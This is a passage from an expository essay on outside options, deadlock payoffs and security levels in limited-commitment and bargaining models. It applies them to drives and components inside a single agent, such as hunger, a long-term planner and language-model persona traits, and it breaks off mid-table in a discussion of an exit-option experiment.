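# What counts as an outside option for a component that cannot leave its agent

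## The walk-away payoff in limited-commitment models

In economics, an outside option is what a party to an arrangement gets by leaving it for good and dealing with someone else, or with no one. The idea helps explain why people keep to agreements that no court enforces, and how they split the gains. For example, a worker who could earn 50 elsewhere will not stay for 40. This reasoning suits workers, firms and spouses because they still exist after the arrangement ends.

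Some writers apply the same reasoning to the parts of a single agent. A person on a diet can look like two parties with a shaky deal, one concerned with dinner and the other with next summer. But neither party can leave the person, so it is unclear what either gets if it stops cooperating. The economic models can't predict anything without that payoff.

### Components

A component is a part of an agent that a theorist treats as having its own payoff. A composite agent is one described as several components that share a body, an output or a set of parameters.

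Hunger is the most concrete example. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, gave male mice food and a receptive female in their home cages, and varied how hungry the males were. Hungrier males spent less time mating, but hunger made no difference to mating when the food was removed. The males also ate less when the female was present, however hungry they were. The researchers describe motivational systems as competing for expression. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, identified part of the mechanism. They found that one group of hunger-sensitive neurons amplifies the brain's dopamine response to food and suppresses its response to other rewards. A theorist who treats hunger as a component takes the relief of hunger as its payoff.

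A long-term planner is harder to identify. It is whatever part of a person saves for retirement or sets the alarm for six. Its payoff is how the person's life goes over years, and it conflicts with components whose payoff comes within hours.

The third example is a behavioural tendency in a language model, such as sycophancy, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. Researchers represent such a trait as a "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), these directions change most early in training and continue to be refined afterwards. A direction alone has no payoff. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model each component as a probability distribution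 over outcomes and define its payoff as the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. They warn that such a component need not match any circuit that could be found in the network.

Some agents are designed with separate components. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) describes simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables in balance. Some consisted of subagents, each designed with a literal "payoff of its own" tied to one need, while others pursued a single aggregate measure of success. The modular agents coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs.

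A component cannot leave its agent if nothing it can do would make its payoff independent of what the agent does. A worker who quits can stop caring what the old firm decides, but hunger has no comparable move. Even if its arrangement with the other drives breaks down, its payoff still depends on whether the agent eats.

### Agreements without enforcement

The economic models that come closest to this situation assume limited commitment, meaning the parties can agree on a plan but cannot bind themselves to follow it later. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) uses marriage to distinguish limited commitment from full commitment and no commitment. Under full commitment, spouses agree when they marry how they will divide whatever they later have, and the weight of each spouse's interests never changes. Under no commitment, they bargain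 again in every period. Under limited commitment, they keep to the plan until one spouse would be better off outside the marriage. If the couple can renegotiate, that spouse's weight then rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving.

The participation constraint requires that a party never expect less from keeping to the plan than from dropping it. The constraint affects the division only when it binds, and it then shifts the division in favour of the party that could otherwise do better elsewhere.

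Under limited commitment, if a raise some years ago made a wife's constraint bind, her weight in the household should still be higher today. Under full commitment the raise would never have affected her weight, and under no commitment only current wages would matter. Chiappori and colleagues tested these predictions in 15 European countries, using survey data from 2005 to 2019. They rejected both full and no commitment in all but four countries, and they could not reject limited commitment in any, except perhaps marginally in Greece. This does not confirm limited commitment, but in most countries the estimated effects of past wages also had the sign it predicts.

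The approach goes back to Thomas and Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988). In their model, a risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse worker agree on a steady wage, but either can renege without penalty and buy or sell labour at the market wage, which fluctuates. In the best self-enforcing contract, each market wage has a band of acceptable contract wages. The contract wage stays the same while it lies inside the current band, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

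### Kocherlakota's risk-sharing game

A simpler game shows more clearly what the walk-away payoff consists of. In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1993) had in mind gift-giving in societies without formal asset markets, where people helped each other through bad times although no "gift police" forced them to. Its published successor, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1996), became a standard reference for limited commitment.

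Two people live forever. Each period they receive one unit of a perishable good, split at random so that one person gets an endowment of y and the other gets 1 − y. The draws are independent over time and favour neither person. After both see the draw, they simultaneously choose how much of their endowments to give each other, possibly nothing, and then eat what they hold. They cannot sign a contract.

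Each person gets utility u(c) from eating an amount c, and eating a little more is worth more to someone who has little. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. Since both people dislike risk and the total never varies, the ideal arrangement gives each of them a constant share whatever the draw. This requires the lucky person to give some of their draw to the other today, and they have a reason to do so because anyone who is rich now is sure to be poor later.

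If the lucky person refuses to give, the harshest available response is autarky, in which each party consumes only what it owns and transfers nothing. Autarky is an equilibrium, because giving is pointless if the other person will never give anything back. It is also the worst equilibrium. To see why, let M be the lowest lifetime utility that any equilibrium can deliver, counted before the first draw. In any equilibrium, a person could transfer nothing today, consume at least y, and expect at least M from tomorrow on. So M is at least the average of u(y) plus βM, and rearranging gives M ≥ (average of u(y)) / (1 − β), which is the value of autarky.

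This also makes autarky the security level of the game, the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

Because autarky is the worst available punishment, it settles which plans can survive. A plan is sustainable if and only if, for both people and after every possible history,

u(c) + βV(plan) ≥ u(y) + βV(autarky)

c is what the plan lets the person eat this period, and each V is the expected discounted utility from next period on. The left side is the value of following the plan, and the right side is the value of eating their whole endowment today and living in autarky from tomorrow.

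Koeppl's lecture notes *Dynamic Contracts* (2014) explain why the condition is sufficient. Suppose each person makes the agreed transfers as long as both have done so in the past, and never transfers anything again once either has failed to. If the inequality holds, neither person gains by breaking this rule. The condition is also necessary, because anyone offered less than the right side would walk away as soon as a payment came due.

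### How the fallback payoff limits cooperation

Kocherlakota gives a small example. Each period, one of two people, with equal chances, receives the whole unit and the other receives nothing. Let u be the square root of consumption, so that eating the whole unit yields 1, half yields about 0.707 and nothing yields 0. Let β be 0.5.

Under equal sharing, each person gets a payoff of 0.707 in every period, worth 0.707 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.414 in total. A lucky person who refuses to share gets 1 today and autarky from tomorrow on. Autarky yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5 per period, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 tomorrow and 0.5 today. Refusing is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which exceeds 1.414, so equal sharing fails. Unequal constant shares also fail, because the person with the smaller share would have even more reason to refuse.

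The constraint still allows a plan in which the lucky person keeps 0.64 and hands over 0.36. The lucky person then gets utility of 0.8 and the unlucky one 0.6, so each averages 0.7 per period. For the lucky person, the plan is worth 0.8 today plus 0.7 for the future, which exactly matches the 1.5 from refusing. The average of 0.7 is close to the 0.707 of equal sharing and far above the 0.5 of autarky. With square-root utility and a real chance of owning nothing, some sharing survives as long as the parties care about the future at all.

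More patience restores equal sharing. Multiplying the constraint through by 1 − β puts everything in per-period terms:

0.707 ≥ (1 − β) × 1 + β × 0.5

This holds once β reaches about 0.586.

Now change only what follows a refusal. Suppose a defector still ate the whole unit today but got a payoff of 0 for ever after. The 0.5 in the inequality becomes 0, and equal sharing holds from a β of about 0.293. For a general per-period fallback payoff f, the threshold is 0.293 / (1 − f):

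| Payoff per period after refusal | Lowest β at which equal sharing holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 |
| 0.25 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 (autarky) | 0.586 |
| 0.6 | 0.732 |
| 0.7 | 0.976 |
| 0.707 or more | none |

Two people with the same tastes and the same luck may or may not be able to share fully, depending on what each would get by walking away, even if neither ever does. A higher walk-away payoff makes cooperation harder. Kocherlakota notes that if endowments become riskier without changing their range, autarky gets worse and full sharing becomes easier to sustain.

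A fallback payoff of 0 would require a sanction beyond those in Kocherlakota's game, where nobody can take a person's endowment away. *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997) includes a further sanction. A household that breaks its promise loses future insurance and also suffers a direct penalty, such as social stigma. In Kocherlakota's example with β = 0.5, refusal beats equal sharing by only 0.086, so a penalty of that size would be enough to prevent refusal.

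### An endowment instead of a door

In Kocherlakota's game, a person who refuses to share stays in the same two-person world and receives endowments from the same source as before. The only change is that the transfers stop and each person eats what he or she owns. Economists nonetheless describe such a refusal as walking away. Koeppl speaks of a household that can "walk away from the insurance scheme" and calls what it then gets its outside option.

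In the 1993 draft, Kocherlakota distinguishes autarky, which he calls a "harsh threat point," from an outside option, which he says could be added to the game. Adding one would make failure less painful, so the parties could sustain fewer plans.

The villagers in the study by Ligon and colleagues are in the same position. After a breach of trust, two farming households both stay where they are, and each lives on its own crops without the other's help. Ligon and colleagues fitted this limited-commitment model to consumption data collected from three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984, and compared it with a model of full insurance. The limited-commitment model explained the data better in all three villages, but it predicted more insurance than the households had, and a household's own income still helped to predict what it consumed.

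*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) sets out a general model in which either the firm or the worker can quit at the start of any period. Whoever quits gets an outside option, whose value depends on the state of the economy, minus the cost of quitting. That value comes from other firms and other workers, so without them the worker would have nowhere else to work. In the risk-sharing game, by contrast, the threat to stop cooperating works without any third party.

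These models can apply to a component that cannot leave its agent, since the two people in Kocherlakota's model cannot leave either. The game requires each party to have a private endowment, something it can consume without the other's consent.

### Two payoffs on one side of the constraint

The right side of the participation constraint, u(y) + βV(autarky), combines the deviation payoff, u(y), which a party gets when it breaks the arrangement, with the fallback payoff, V(autarky), which it gets afterward. In Kocherlakota's game, both payoffs come from the same endowment, so the distinction is easy to miss.

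The deviation payoff and the fallback payoff can change independently. In the example, the deviation payoff is 1 and the fallback payoff under autarky is 0.5 per period. Suppose that hiding the surplus spoils some of it, so that a refusal yields only 0.9 today, while the autarky payoff stays the same. Equal sharing can then be sustained from a β of about 0.482 instead of 0.586. At a β of 0.5, this small change in the deviation payoff is enough to make full cooperation sustainable.

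The relative weight of the two payoffs depends on how patient the party is. In per-period terms, the deviation payoff has a weight of 1 − β and the fallback payoff a weight of β. If β is 0.9, the gain from one day's cheating gets a tenth of the weight and everything after it gets nine tenths. An impatient party, with β below 0.5, gives more weight to the deviation payoff.

Models differ in how they treat the immediate gain from cheating and the payoff that follows. In Thomas and Worrall's labour model, a party quits before any work is done or wages are paid, so there is no separate gain from cheating, and a single outside option covers both the present and the future. *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection* (Saunders, 2007) keeps the immediate gain but allows the punishment that follows to be any equilibrium, harsh or mild.

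Anyone who proposes a substitute for exit inside an agent has to say whether it stands in for the deviation payoff or the fallback payoff. If a dieter eats a whole cake one evening, we have some evidence about the deviation payoff of whatever component was behind the lapse, but none about its fallback payoff, which depends on the following weeks. After the same lapse, one dieter may give up the diet, while another may go back to it and stop keeping cake in the house.

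### What a drive owns

Hunger has no equivalent of the endowment y in Kocherlakota's game, which is a quantity of food that one person holds before the two have agreed on anything. In the experiment with the mice, feeding and mating compete for the animal's behaviour over the next twenty minutes. Food in the cage adds nothing to hunger's payoff until the mouse eats it, and the mouse needs the same body to eat and to mate.

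Setting y to zero, on the grounds that a component owns nothing, doesn't solve the problem. The right side of the constraint would also be zero, so every plan would satisfy it. Any arrangement would be stable, including one that neglected a component completely and forever. The component would also have nothing to transfer and therefore no move in the game, so the model would be a poor description of someone who breaks the same diet every week.

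The opposite answer is that each component owns all of the agent's behaviour and gives some of it up for the others. Hunger could then threaten to take back its twenty minutes, but the drive to mate and the fear of predators have equally good claims to them. In Kocherlakota's game, the endowments always add up to exactly one unit because the draw settles who owns what before anyone chooses. No draw has divided the twenty minutes among the components, so u(y) and V(autarky) are undefined until someone specifies who gets those minutes when cooperation stops.

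## Leaving, deadlock and breakdown: three different fallback payoffs

When bargaining theorists study people, they also ask what each party gets without an agreement. This fallback payoff depends on whether one party leaves for good, both stay while the dispute continues, or the relationship ends for everyone. The three kinds of payoff affect the final deal differently.

### A house for sale

Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) uses a house sale as an example. Aruna owns the house and won't sell it for less than £50,000. Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they are equally impatient they will probably settle on £60,000.

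Suppose another buyer has made Aruna a firm offer. That offer is her outside option, and she can accept it only by ending her talks with Mohan.

Her deadlock payoff is what she gets while the dispute lasts and nobody leaves. Here it is the benefit of living in the house while she and Mohan haggle. Muthoo calls it an inside option.

The talks might also collapse without either party choosing to end them. In Muthoo's example, the housing market picks up and Mohan can no longer afford a price that Aruna would accept. She sells to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and he gains £7,000 by buying a different house. These are their breakdown payoffs, which are what each party gets if the relationship ends for everyone, whether by choice or by accident.

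Each party decides whether to use its own outside option, but both receive breakdown payoffs if the talks break down, even if one wanted to continue. In *Bargaining with Outside Options*, Binmore and Eguia (2017) define the breakdown point as the pair of payoffs if one player irrevocably abandons the talks and both take their best alternatives. Their deadlock point is the pair of payoffs if the players bargain forever without agreeing.

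*Inside Options* (Muthoo, 1999) puts a value on deadlock. If a seller gets a benefit of g per year from a house and discounts the future at a rate r, keeping the house forever is worth g/r, and keeping it during a dispute of t years is worth (g/r)(1 − e^(−rt)). With a benefit of £2,500 a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, keeping the house forever is worth £50,000, which would explain why Aruna won't sell for less. A one-year dispute gives her about £2,440.

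One way to tell an outside option from a deadlock payoff is to check whether a party could collect it and still keep negotiating. If so, it is a deadlock payoff. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, applies this test to a miner who had promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. In a simplified version of the case, restoration would cost the miner $30,000 and be worth $8,000 to the farmer, so the miner would rather pay the farmer to waive the duty. Restoring the soil would leave nothing to negotiate, so restoration is an outside option, and Wickelgren argues that the miner therefore needs to pay only $8,000. If restoration were a deadlock payoff, the miner would pay $19,000, which is the farmer's $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 saved by not restoring the soil.

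By contrast, if a court enforces a contract to buy coal every month, the seller keeps earning from it while the two sides negotiate an end to it, so those earnings are a deadlock payoff.

### Offers and counteroffers

The standard explanation of why the two payoffs work differently comes from a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties, A and B, have 100 to divide. A proposes a division. If B accepts, the game ends. If B rejects it, some time passes and B proposes a division to A. They take turns until someone accepts. Delay makes a share worth less, since 1 in the next round is worth only δ now, where δ is a little below 1.

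A proposer offers just enough to get a yes. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. If B rejects A's offer, B becomes the proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth δx now. A therefore has to offer B δx and keeps the rest:

x = 100 − δx, so x = 100 / (1 + δ)

With δ at 0.9, A keeps 52.6 and B gets 47.4. With δ at 0.99, they get 50.3 and 49.7. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50–50. B gets about half because it could make a counteroffer, even though it accepts the first offer.

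The even split also depends on equal patience. In Muthoo's example, a Mohan who desperately needs a house pays a very patient Aruna £69,000.

Now suppose that B can respond to an offer by leaving and getting 30 elsewhere. B would get about 50 by staying, so B's threat to leave is not credible, meaning that B would not want to carry it out when the time came. A knows this and offers no more than before. If B could get 60 elsewhere, B would leave rather than accept 50, so A would have to offer 60 but would not need to offer more.

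Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than what the party would get without it. The party then gets exactly the value of the option.

Suppose instead that B's 30 is a deadlock payoff. B would collect 30 in total if the dispute lasted forever, and collects 30(1 − δ) of it in each round without agreement. Let b be the least that B will accept from A, and let b′ be what B keeps when B proposes. A gets nothing during a dispute. Each responder must get as much from accepting as from waiting, so

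b = 30(1 − δ) + δb′

100 − b′ = δ(100 − b)

Solving these gives b = (30 + 100δ) / (1 + δ). With δ at 0.99, B gets 64.8, and as the rounds get shorter, B's share approaches 65.

B gets more than half even though 30 is well below 50. B doesn't have to threaten anything, because it receives the payments in any round without agreement. B therefore loses less than A from each round of delay, and A accepts a smaller share to avoid it.

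A quicker way to get the same answer is to give each party its deadlock payoff and split the rest equally, so B gets 30 + 70/2 = 65. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over a disagreement point. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties are assumed to get if they don't agree. Binmore and Eguia use the deadlock payoffs as the disagreement point, after ruling out any deal that gives someone less than their outside option.

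The table shows what B gets out of 100 when A has no fallback payoff of either kind:

| Size of B's fallback payoff | B's share if it is an outside option | B's share if it is a deadlock payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 |

The same holds for Aruna. If living in the house forever were worth £56,000 to her instead of £50,000, the price would rise to £63,000, but a rival offer of £56,000 would leave the price at £60,000.

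It also makes no difference how bad an unused outside option is. Muthoo imagines a thief who has stolen a million dollars and a corrupt policeman who catches him. They settle on a bribe of half a million, however heavy the penalty for theft, because the policeman would get nothing for reporting the thief and so has no wish to do it. By the same reasoning, a component that cannot leave its agent bargains no worse than one that could leave but would do badly elsewhere.

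These results assume that a refusal leads to another offer. Binmore and Eguia contrast this with a game in which both players name their demands simultaneously, and incompatible demands end the talks for good. In that game the breakdown point is the right disagreement point, and an alternative worth 30 to B does give B 65. They doubt that many real negotiations work this way, because little stops a refused party from trying again. Drives are even less able to make a final offer, since someone who resists lunch at noon will be hungry again at one.

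### What people do in the laboratory

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against the conventional method, which treats outside options as disagreement payoffs and splits the remainder equally. If one player has an outside option worth 30 out of 100, the conventional method predicts that this player gets 65, and the principle predicts 50. The subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. The experimenters allocated the options at random, and only a person who had just received an offer could leave. The principle predicted the outcomes better.

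Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test in Oslo in 2021 and 2022 with more extreme options. Pairs of students divided 80 units, and each student had an outside option of 20 or 60. The total and the options shrank by 10 percent after each round. A responder who left received their outside option, and the proposer got nothing.

Responders with an option of 20 averaged between 42 and 52 percent of the total, and those with an option of 60 averaged between 70 and 75 percent. The principle predicts 47 percent for the responder if both students had 20, and 75 percent for a responder with 60. Starting the split from the payoffs after the responder's exit would have given responders 62.5 and 87.5 percent, well above what they received.

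The principle predicted poorly when only the proposer had the option of 60. If the responder rejected the first offer, the proposer would be the next to respond and could leave with the equivalent of three quarters of the total. The responder should therefore have settled for 20, which is 25 percent of the total. These responders instead averaged 52 percent when the options were random and 42 percent when students had earned them in a coding task. Responders also walked out in 26 percent of matches with random options and 41 percent with earned ones, although the model predicts immediate agreement.

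Brekke and colleagues also note that the theory gives a single prediction only if responders alone can leave. If a proposer can leave after a rejection, there may be several equilibria.

People don't follow the theory closely when they bargain from disagreement payoffs either. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. A deadlock payoff of 30 may therefore move two real people only part of the way towards 65.

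### Holding out for a wage

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, used the distinction to explain why unemployment rises so much in recessions. In the standard model of the labour market, a job-seeker and an employer bargain as if failure would send both back to the market. When productivity falls, jobs elsewhere get worse too, so the job-seeker accepts a lower wage. In Hall and Milgrom's version of that model, wages change by 93 percent of any change in productivity. Employers then have nearly as much reason to hire as before, so unemployment hardly rises in the model, far less than it does in real recessions.

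Hall and Milgrom argue that once a job-seeker and a suitable employer have found each other, they can credibly threaten only to hold out, because both would lose by walking away. For example, when General Motors and the United Auto Workers bargain over wages, the union saves up a strike fund and the company builds up inventories, but neither seriously considers parting for good. A law that made it costlier for the company to dismiss its workers during a strike should therefore have no effect on the wage.

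In their model, a day of delay gives the worker time off and benefits worth 0.71 of a day's output, and costs the employer 0.23 of a day's output. Neither figure depends on the state of the labour market. Outside conditions affect the bargain directly only through the 0.55 percent chance each day that the job disappears during the talks. Wages therefore fall less in a recession, and hiring falls more.

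Unemployment in the model has a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points, which matches Hall and Milgrom's estimate of the part that productivity explains. The standard model produces 0.17. Hall and Milgrom chose the daily chance of losing the job to produce this match, so it isn't an independent test, and they offer no direct evidence on how wages respond. Their better argument is that the rest of the model needs only ordinary assumptions. A rival model that keeps the standard bargain produces the same swings only if labour supply is more than twice as responsive as research suggests.

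### Changing partners without leaving

Aruna's rival offer had a fixed value, but in a group that nobody can leave, the only alternative partners are other members, who will also want to bargain.

Binmore and Eguia describe three players, any two of whom can agree to share a prize and leave the third with nothing. None of them has anywhere to go outside the group, but while the first bargains with the second, whatever the third would agree to serves as the first player's outside option. A person's drives could be in the same position, since a component that can't leave its agent may still be able to swap one ally for another. For example, dinner out with friends satisfies both hunger and the wish for company, at the expense of the drive to save money.

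The outside option principle is much less reliable here. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. Suppose one values the good at 100 and the other at 60. Under the principle, the seller will sell to the first buyer at about 60, since the second would pay up to that much. This is correct if all three behave the same way in every round, regardless of what happened earlier. If their behaviour can depend on the past, any price from 50 to 100 is possible when the players are very patient.

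The price can fall to 50 if a seller who fails to agree with one buyer almost always returns to that buyer. The other buyer then puts little pressure on the price. The price can rise close to 100 if the first buyer's refusal leads the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the second. The first buyer then pays a high price to avoid the delay.

Abreu and Manea restore the principle with two restrictions. A failed negotiation with one buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Both restrictions seem reasonable for strangers in a market. But applying them to drives that have shared a body for decades would require an argument that this history doesn't affect how the drives respond to a refusal.

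### A legislature that nobody can leave

A legislature models a mind better than a house sale does, because its members must keep making decisions together. In a standard model by Baron and Ferejohn (1989), which Binmore and Eguia review, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a budget and the members vote. If a majority rejects the proposal, another round follows. Nobody can leave, so the game has no breakdown point. Deadlock gives everyone zero, because the budget's value shrinks toward zero with delay.

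Binmore and Eguia point out that in public finance, last year's budget usually stays in force when legislators can't agree. Epple and Riordan built this rule into a 1987 model in which players bargain over a new budget every period, and the previous allocation applies again whenever they reject a proposal. Binmore and Eguia call that allocation an endogenous outside option, meaning that it comes from the players' own earlier choices. But nobody has to leave to receive it, so it is a deadlock payoff.

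Such a fallback can preserve an old advantage. Suppose two parties must both consent to any change, and neither looks beyond the current year. They have 100 to divide, and their deadlock payoffs are 30 and 0. They split the remaining 70 equally, so they get 65 and 35, which become their deadlock payoffs the next year. These add up to 100, so no new deal could benefit both, and the split stays the same. If the budget later grows to 120, they share the extra 20 equally and get 75 and 45. The first party is still 30 ahead, even if the source of its original advantage is long gone. Parties who looked further ahead would fight harder over the first split, because a concession would also lower their fallback in later years.

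Theorists can predict less about these legislatures than about ones that divide a single budget. With one budget and a fallback of zero, each member's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which members ignore past events that no longer matter. With a new budget each year and last year's division as the fallback, Kalandrakis (2004) found an equilibrium in which each year's proposer takes everything. Others found equilibria in which a large majority, or everyone, shares equally. Anesi and Seidmann (2015) showed that almost any division can last if at least a majority of members get something.

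### Habit as last year's budget

A component's equivalent of last year's budget is the habit or policy already running. A person who buys a pastry on the way to work every morning will probably buy one tomorrow, even if part of them wants to stop. Until that conflict is settled, hunger gets the pastry and the long-term planner gets nothing. If the person were in the habit of packing a healthy breakfast, the same indecision would favour the planner. A standing order to a savings account favours the planner every month without a new decision.

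A habit gives hunger the missing equivalent of the endowment in Kocherlakota's game. It divides the disputed time or money before bargaining starts, much as the random draw divides the food. Hunger gets the pastry for as long as the dispute lasts, without owning it. The pastry also meets Wickelgren's test for a deadlock payoff, since the person can buy one today and reconsider the habit tomorrow.

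A component with no outside option therefore still has a fallback. If the two-party bargaining model applies, being unable to leave matters only to a component that would have done better elsewhere than under the deal it gets. The habit the agent follows during deadlock always affects the division. For example, if there is 100 to divide and the habit is worth 30 to hunger and nothing to the planner, hunger would get 65, which is its 30 plus half of the remaining 70.

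Habits disadvantage some components because what they want never happens by default. Binmore and Eguia mention a legislative model in which mandatory spending continues from year to year, but discretionary spending drops to zero unless legislators approve it again. The morning pastry is like mandatory spending, while a trip abroad is like discretionary spending because it won't happen unless someone books it. A component that wants the trip has a deadlock payoff of about zero, however much it would enjoy going.

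Habits also form without the components agreeing to them. When a dieter breaks the diet by eating cake one Friday, hunger gains a deviation payoff. After ten Fridays of cake in a row, the dieter may eat it on the eleventh without thinking, and eating cake becomes the starting point for any later dispute about Fridays. So repeated deviations can raise a component's fallback payoff. This can't happen in Kocherlakota's game, where the random draw sets the endowments whatever the players do.

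An agent may have no habit for a new situation. If a mouse encountered food and a mate together for the first time and hesitated between them, it would neither eat nor mate, and both drives would have a deadlock payoff of zero until the mouse chose.

A habit protects a component only if it can't be changed without that component's consent. In a three-member legislature with majority rule, two members can pass a budget that gives the third nothing, whatever the third received last year. Likewise, if the rest of the agent can drop the morning pastry without giving hunger anything in return, hunger keeps its deadlock payoff only until the rest of the agent drops the pastry.

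## The least a locked-in party can be held to

If the rest of the agent can drop the morning pastry without hunger's consent, hunger needs some other protection. The theory of repeated games normally assumes that the same players meet in every period and that they also cannot leave. In general, such a player's protection is its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself.

To find a party's security level, suppose that the others care only about keeping its payoff down, and that it makes the best reply to whatever they do. For party i,

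security level = min (over the others' actions) of max (over i's actions) of i's payoff

No lasting arrangement can give a party less on average than what game theorists call its minmax payoff. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) explain in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, the party can always ignore the arrangement and make its best reply in each period.

In Kocherlakota's game, the security level came from an endowment that nobody could take away. The general definition requires only a list of what each party can do, so it could apply to a drive that owns nothing.

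### A dilemma with and without an exit

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda studied what an exit does to cooperation. *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (2009) starts from this game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **Defect** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a player who defects, the best reply is to defect too, which yields 1. The security level is therefore 1.

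Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect forever. A player who defects gets 9 today and 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of β, cooperation holds if

7 ≥ (1 − β) × 9 + β × 1

which is true from a β of 1/4.

If one player can leave at the end of any period for an exit worth 4 per period, that player can defect, collect 9 and leave before the punishment starts. The 1 in the inequality then becomes 4, and cooperation needs a β of at least 2/5. An exit worth 0.5 changes nothing, because a player who stays and defects already gets at least 1.

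| Exit payoff per period | Lowest β at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None, or anything up to 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 7 or more | none |

In the bargaining model, an outside option worth 4 would not affect a party already getting 7. Here the exit matters even though it is worse than cooperating, because it is better than the punishment. Being unable to leave therefore makes a difference only if leaving would be worth more than the security level.

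Being locked in can also make a party better off. Suppose two players have a discount factor β of 0.3. If neither can leave, they can cooperate and get 7 each per period. If one of them has an exit worth 4 per period, permanent cooperation fails. If they both defect from the start and that player then leaves, the player gets 1 in the first period and 4 in each period after that. This is a discounted average of 1.9 per period, compared with 7 if neither could leave.

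The exit makes the other player easier to discipline. In the model, the player left behind gets 0, which is worse than the 1 from mutual defection, and so needs a β of only 2/9. But cooperation requires both players, and the one who can leave is now harder to discipline than the one who can't.

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda also consider exits of uncertain value. With a β of 0.6, a steady exit worth 6 rules out cooperation. If the exit is instead worth 7.5 or 4.5 with equal chances each period, the player will cooperate until the 7.5 offer arrives. Uncertainty can therefore allow some cooperation that a steady exit of the same average value would prevent, but in their model any exit worth more than the security level makes cooperation harder to sustain than having no exit.

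### Punishments that someone has to carry out

Mutual defection is a credible punishment because nobody wants to cooperate with a defector anyway. Many other punishments are less credible because they hurt the party that imposes them.

Under the folk theorem, parties that are patient enough can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than its security level. In the simplest version, the others punish a party that deviates by holding it to its security level forever, though that threat may not be credible.

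Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which the punisher loses 2 per period while holding the other player to 0. Threatening a reluctant punisher with a longer punishment eventually fails, because whoever imposes that punishment must be threatened with an even longer one, and losses in the distant future count for little. For two players, they solve the problem by having both punish each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

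Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that simple schemes of this kind can sustain any plan that some set of credible threats can sustain. Each player has a worst equilibrium, the worst course of events that everyone would go along with, including the player who suffers. An optimal penal code is a list of these, one per player. Whatever a player's offence, the response is that player's worst equilibrium, and a player who resists it only makes it start again.

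For a locked-in party, the value of this worst equilibrium replaces V(autarky) in the participation constraint. This value is never below the security level but may be above it. In the prisoner's dilemma the value equals the security level, because defecting forever is an equilibrium.

If carrying out a punishment would leave the punishers worse off than refusing, they need a reward afterwards. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the reward has to reach the punisher without also reaching the party it punished. This could be difficult inside an agent. If a planner punishes hunger with a week of strict dieting and its reward is a holiday, the restaurant meals will probably reward hunger too.

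### Partnerships that students could end

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, tested exit options in the laboratory with 291 participants at the University of Pittsburgh. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each person saw whether the joint project had succeeded but not what the partner had done. Each person earned an average of $1.47 per round from mutual cooperation and $1.15, the security level, from mutual defection. After each round, payment had a four in five chance of continuing.

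In most treatments, either partner could end the relationship, and both then received a fixed amount for that round and every later one. The researchers varied this amount from $0.75 to $1.35. In theory, nobody should take an exit worth less than $1.15.

| Exit payoff | Cooperation in round 1 | Share of rounds 2–5 with the pair still together |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | 48.5% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 62.8% | 97.0% |
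| $0.85 | 63.0% | 98.0% |
| $0.95 | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| $1.05 | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| $1.15 | 51.2% | 79.2% |
| $1.25 | 60.2% | 75.8% |
| $1.35 | 53.3% | 74.1% |

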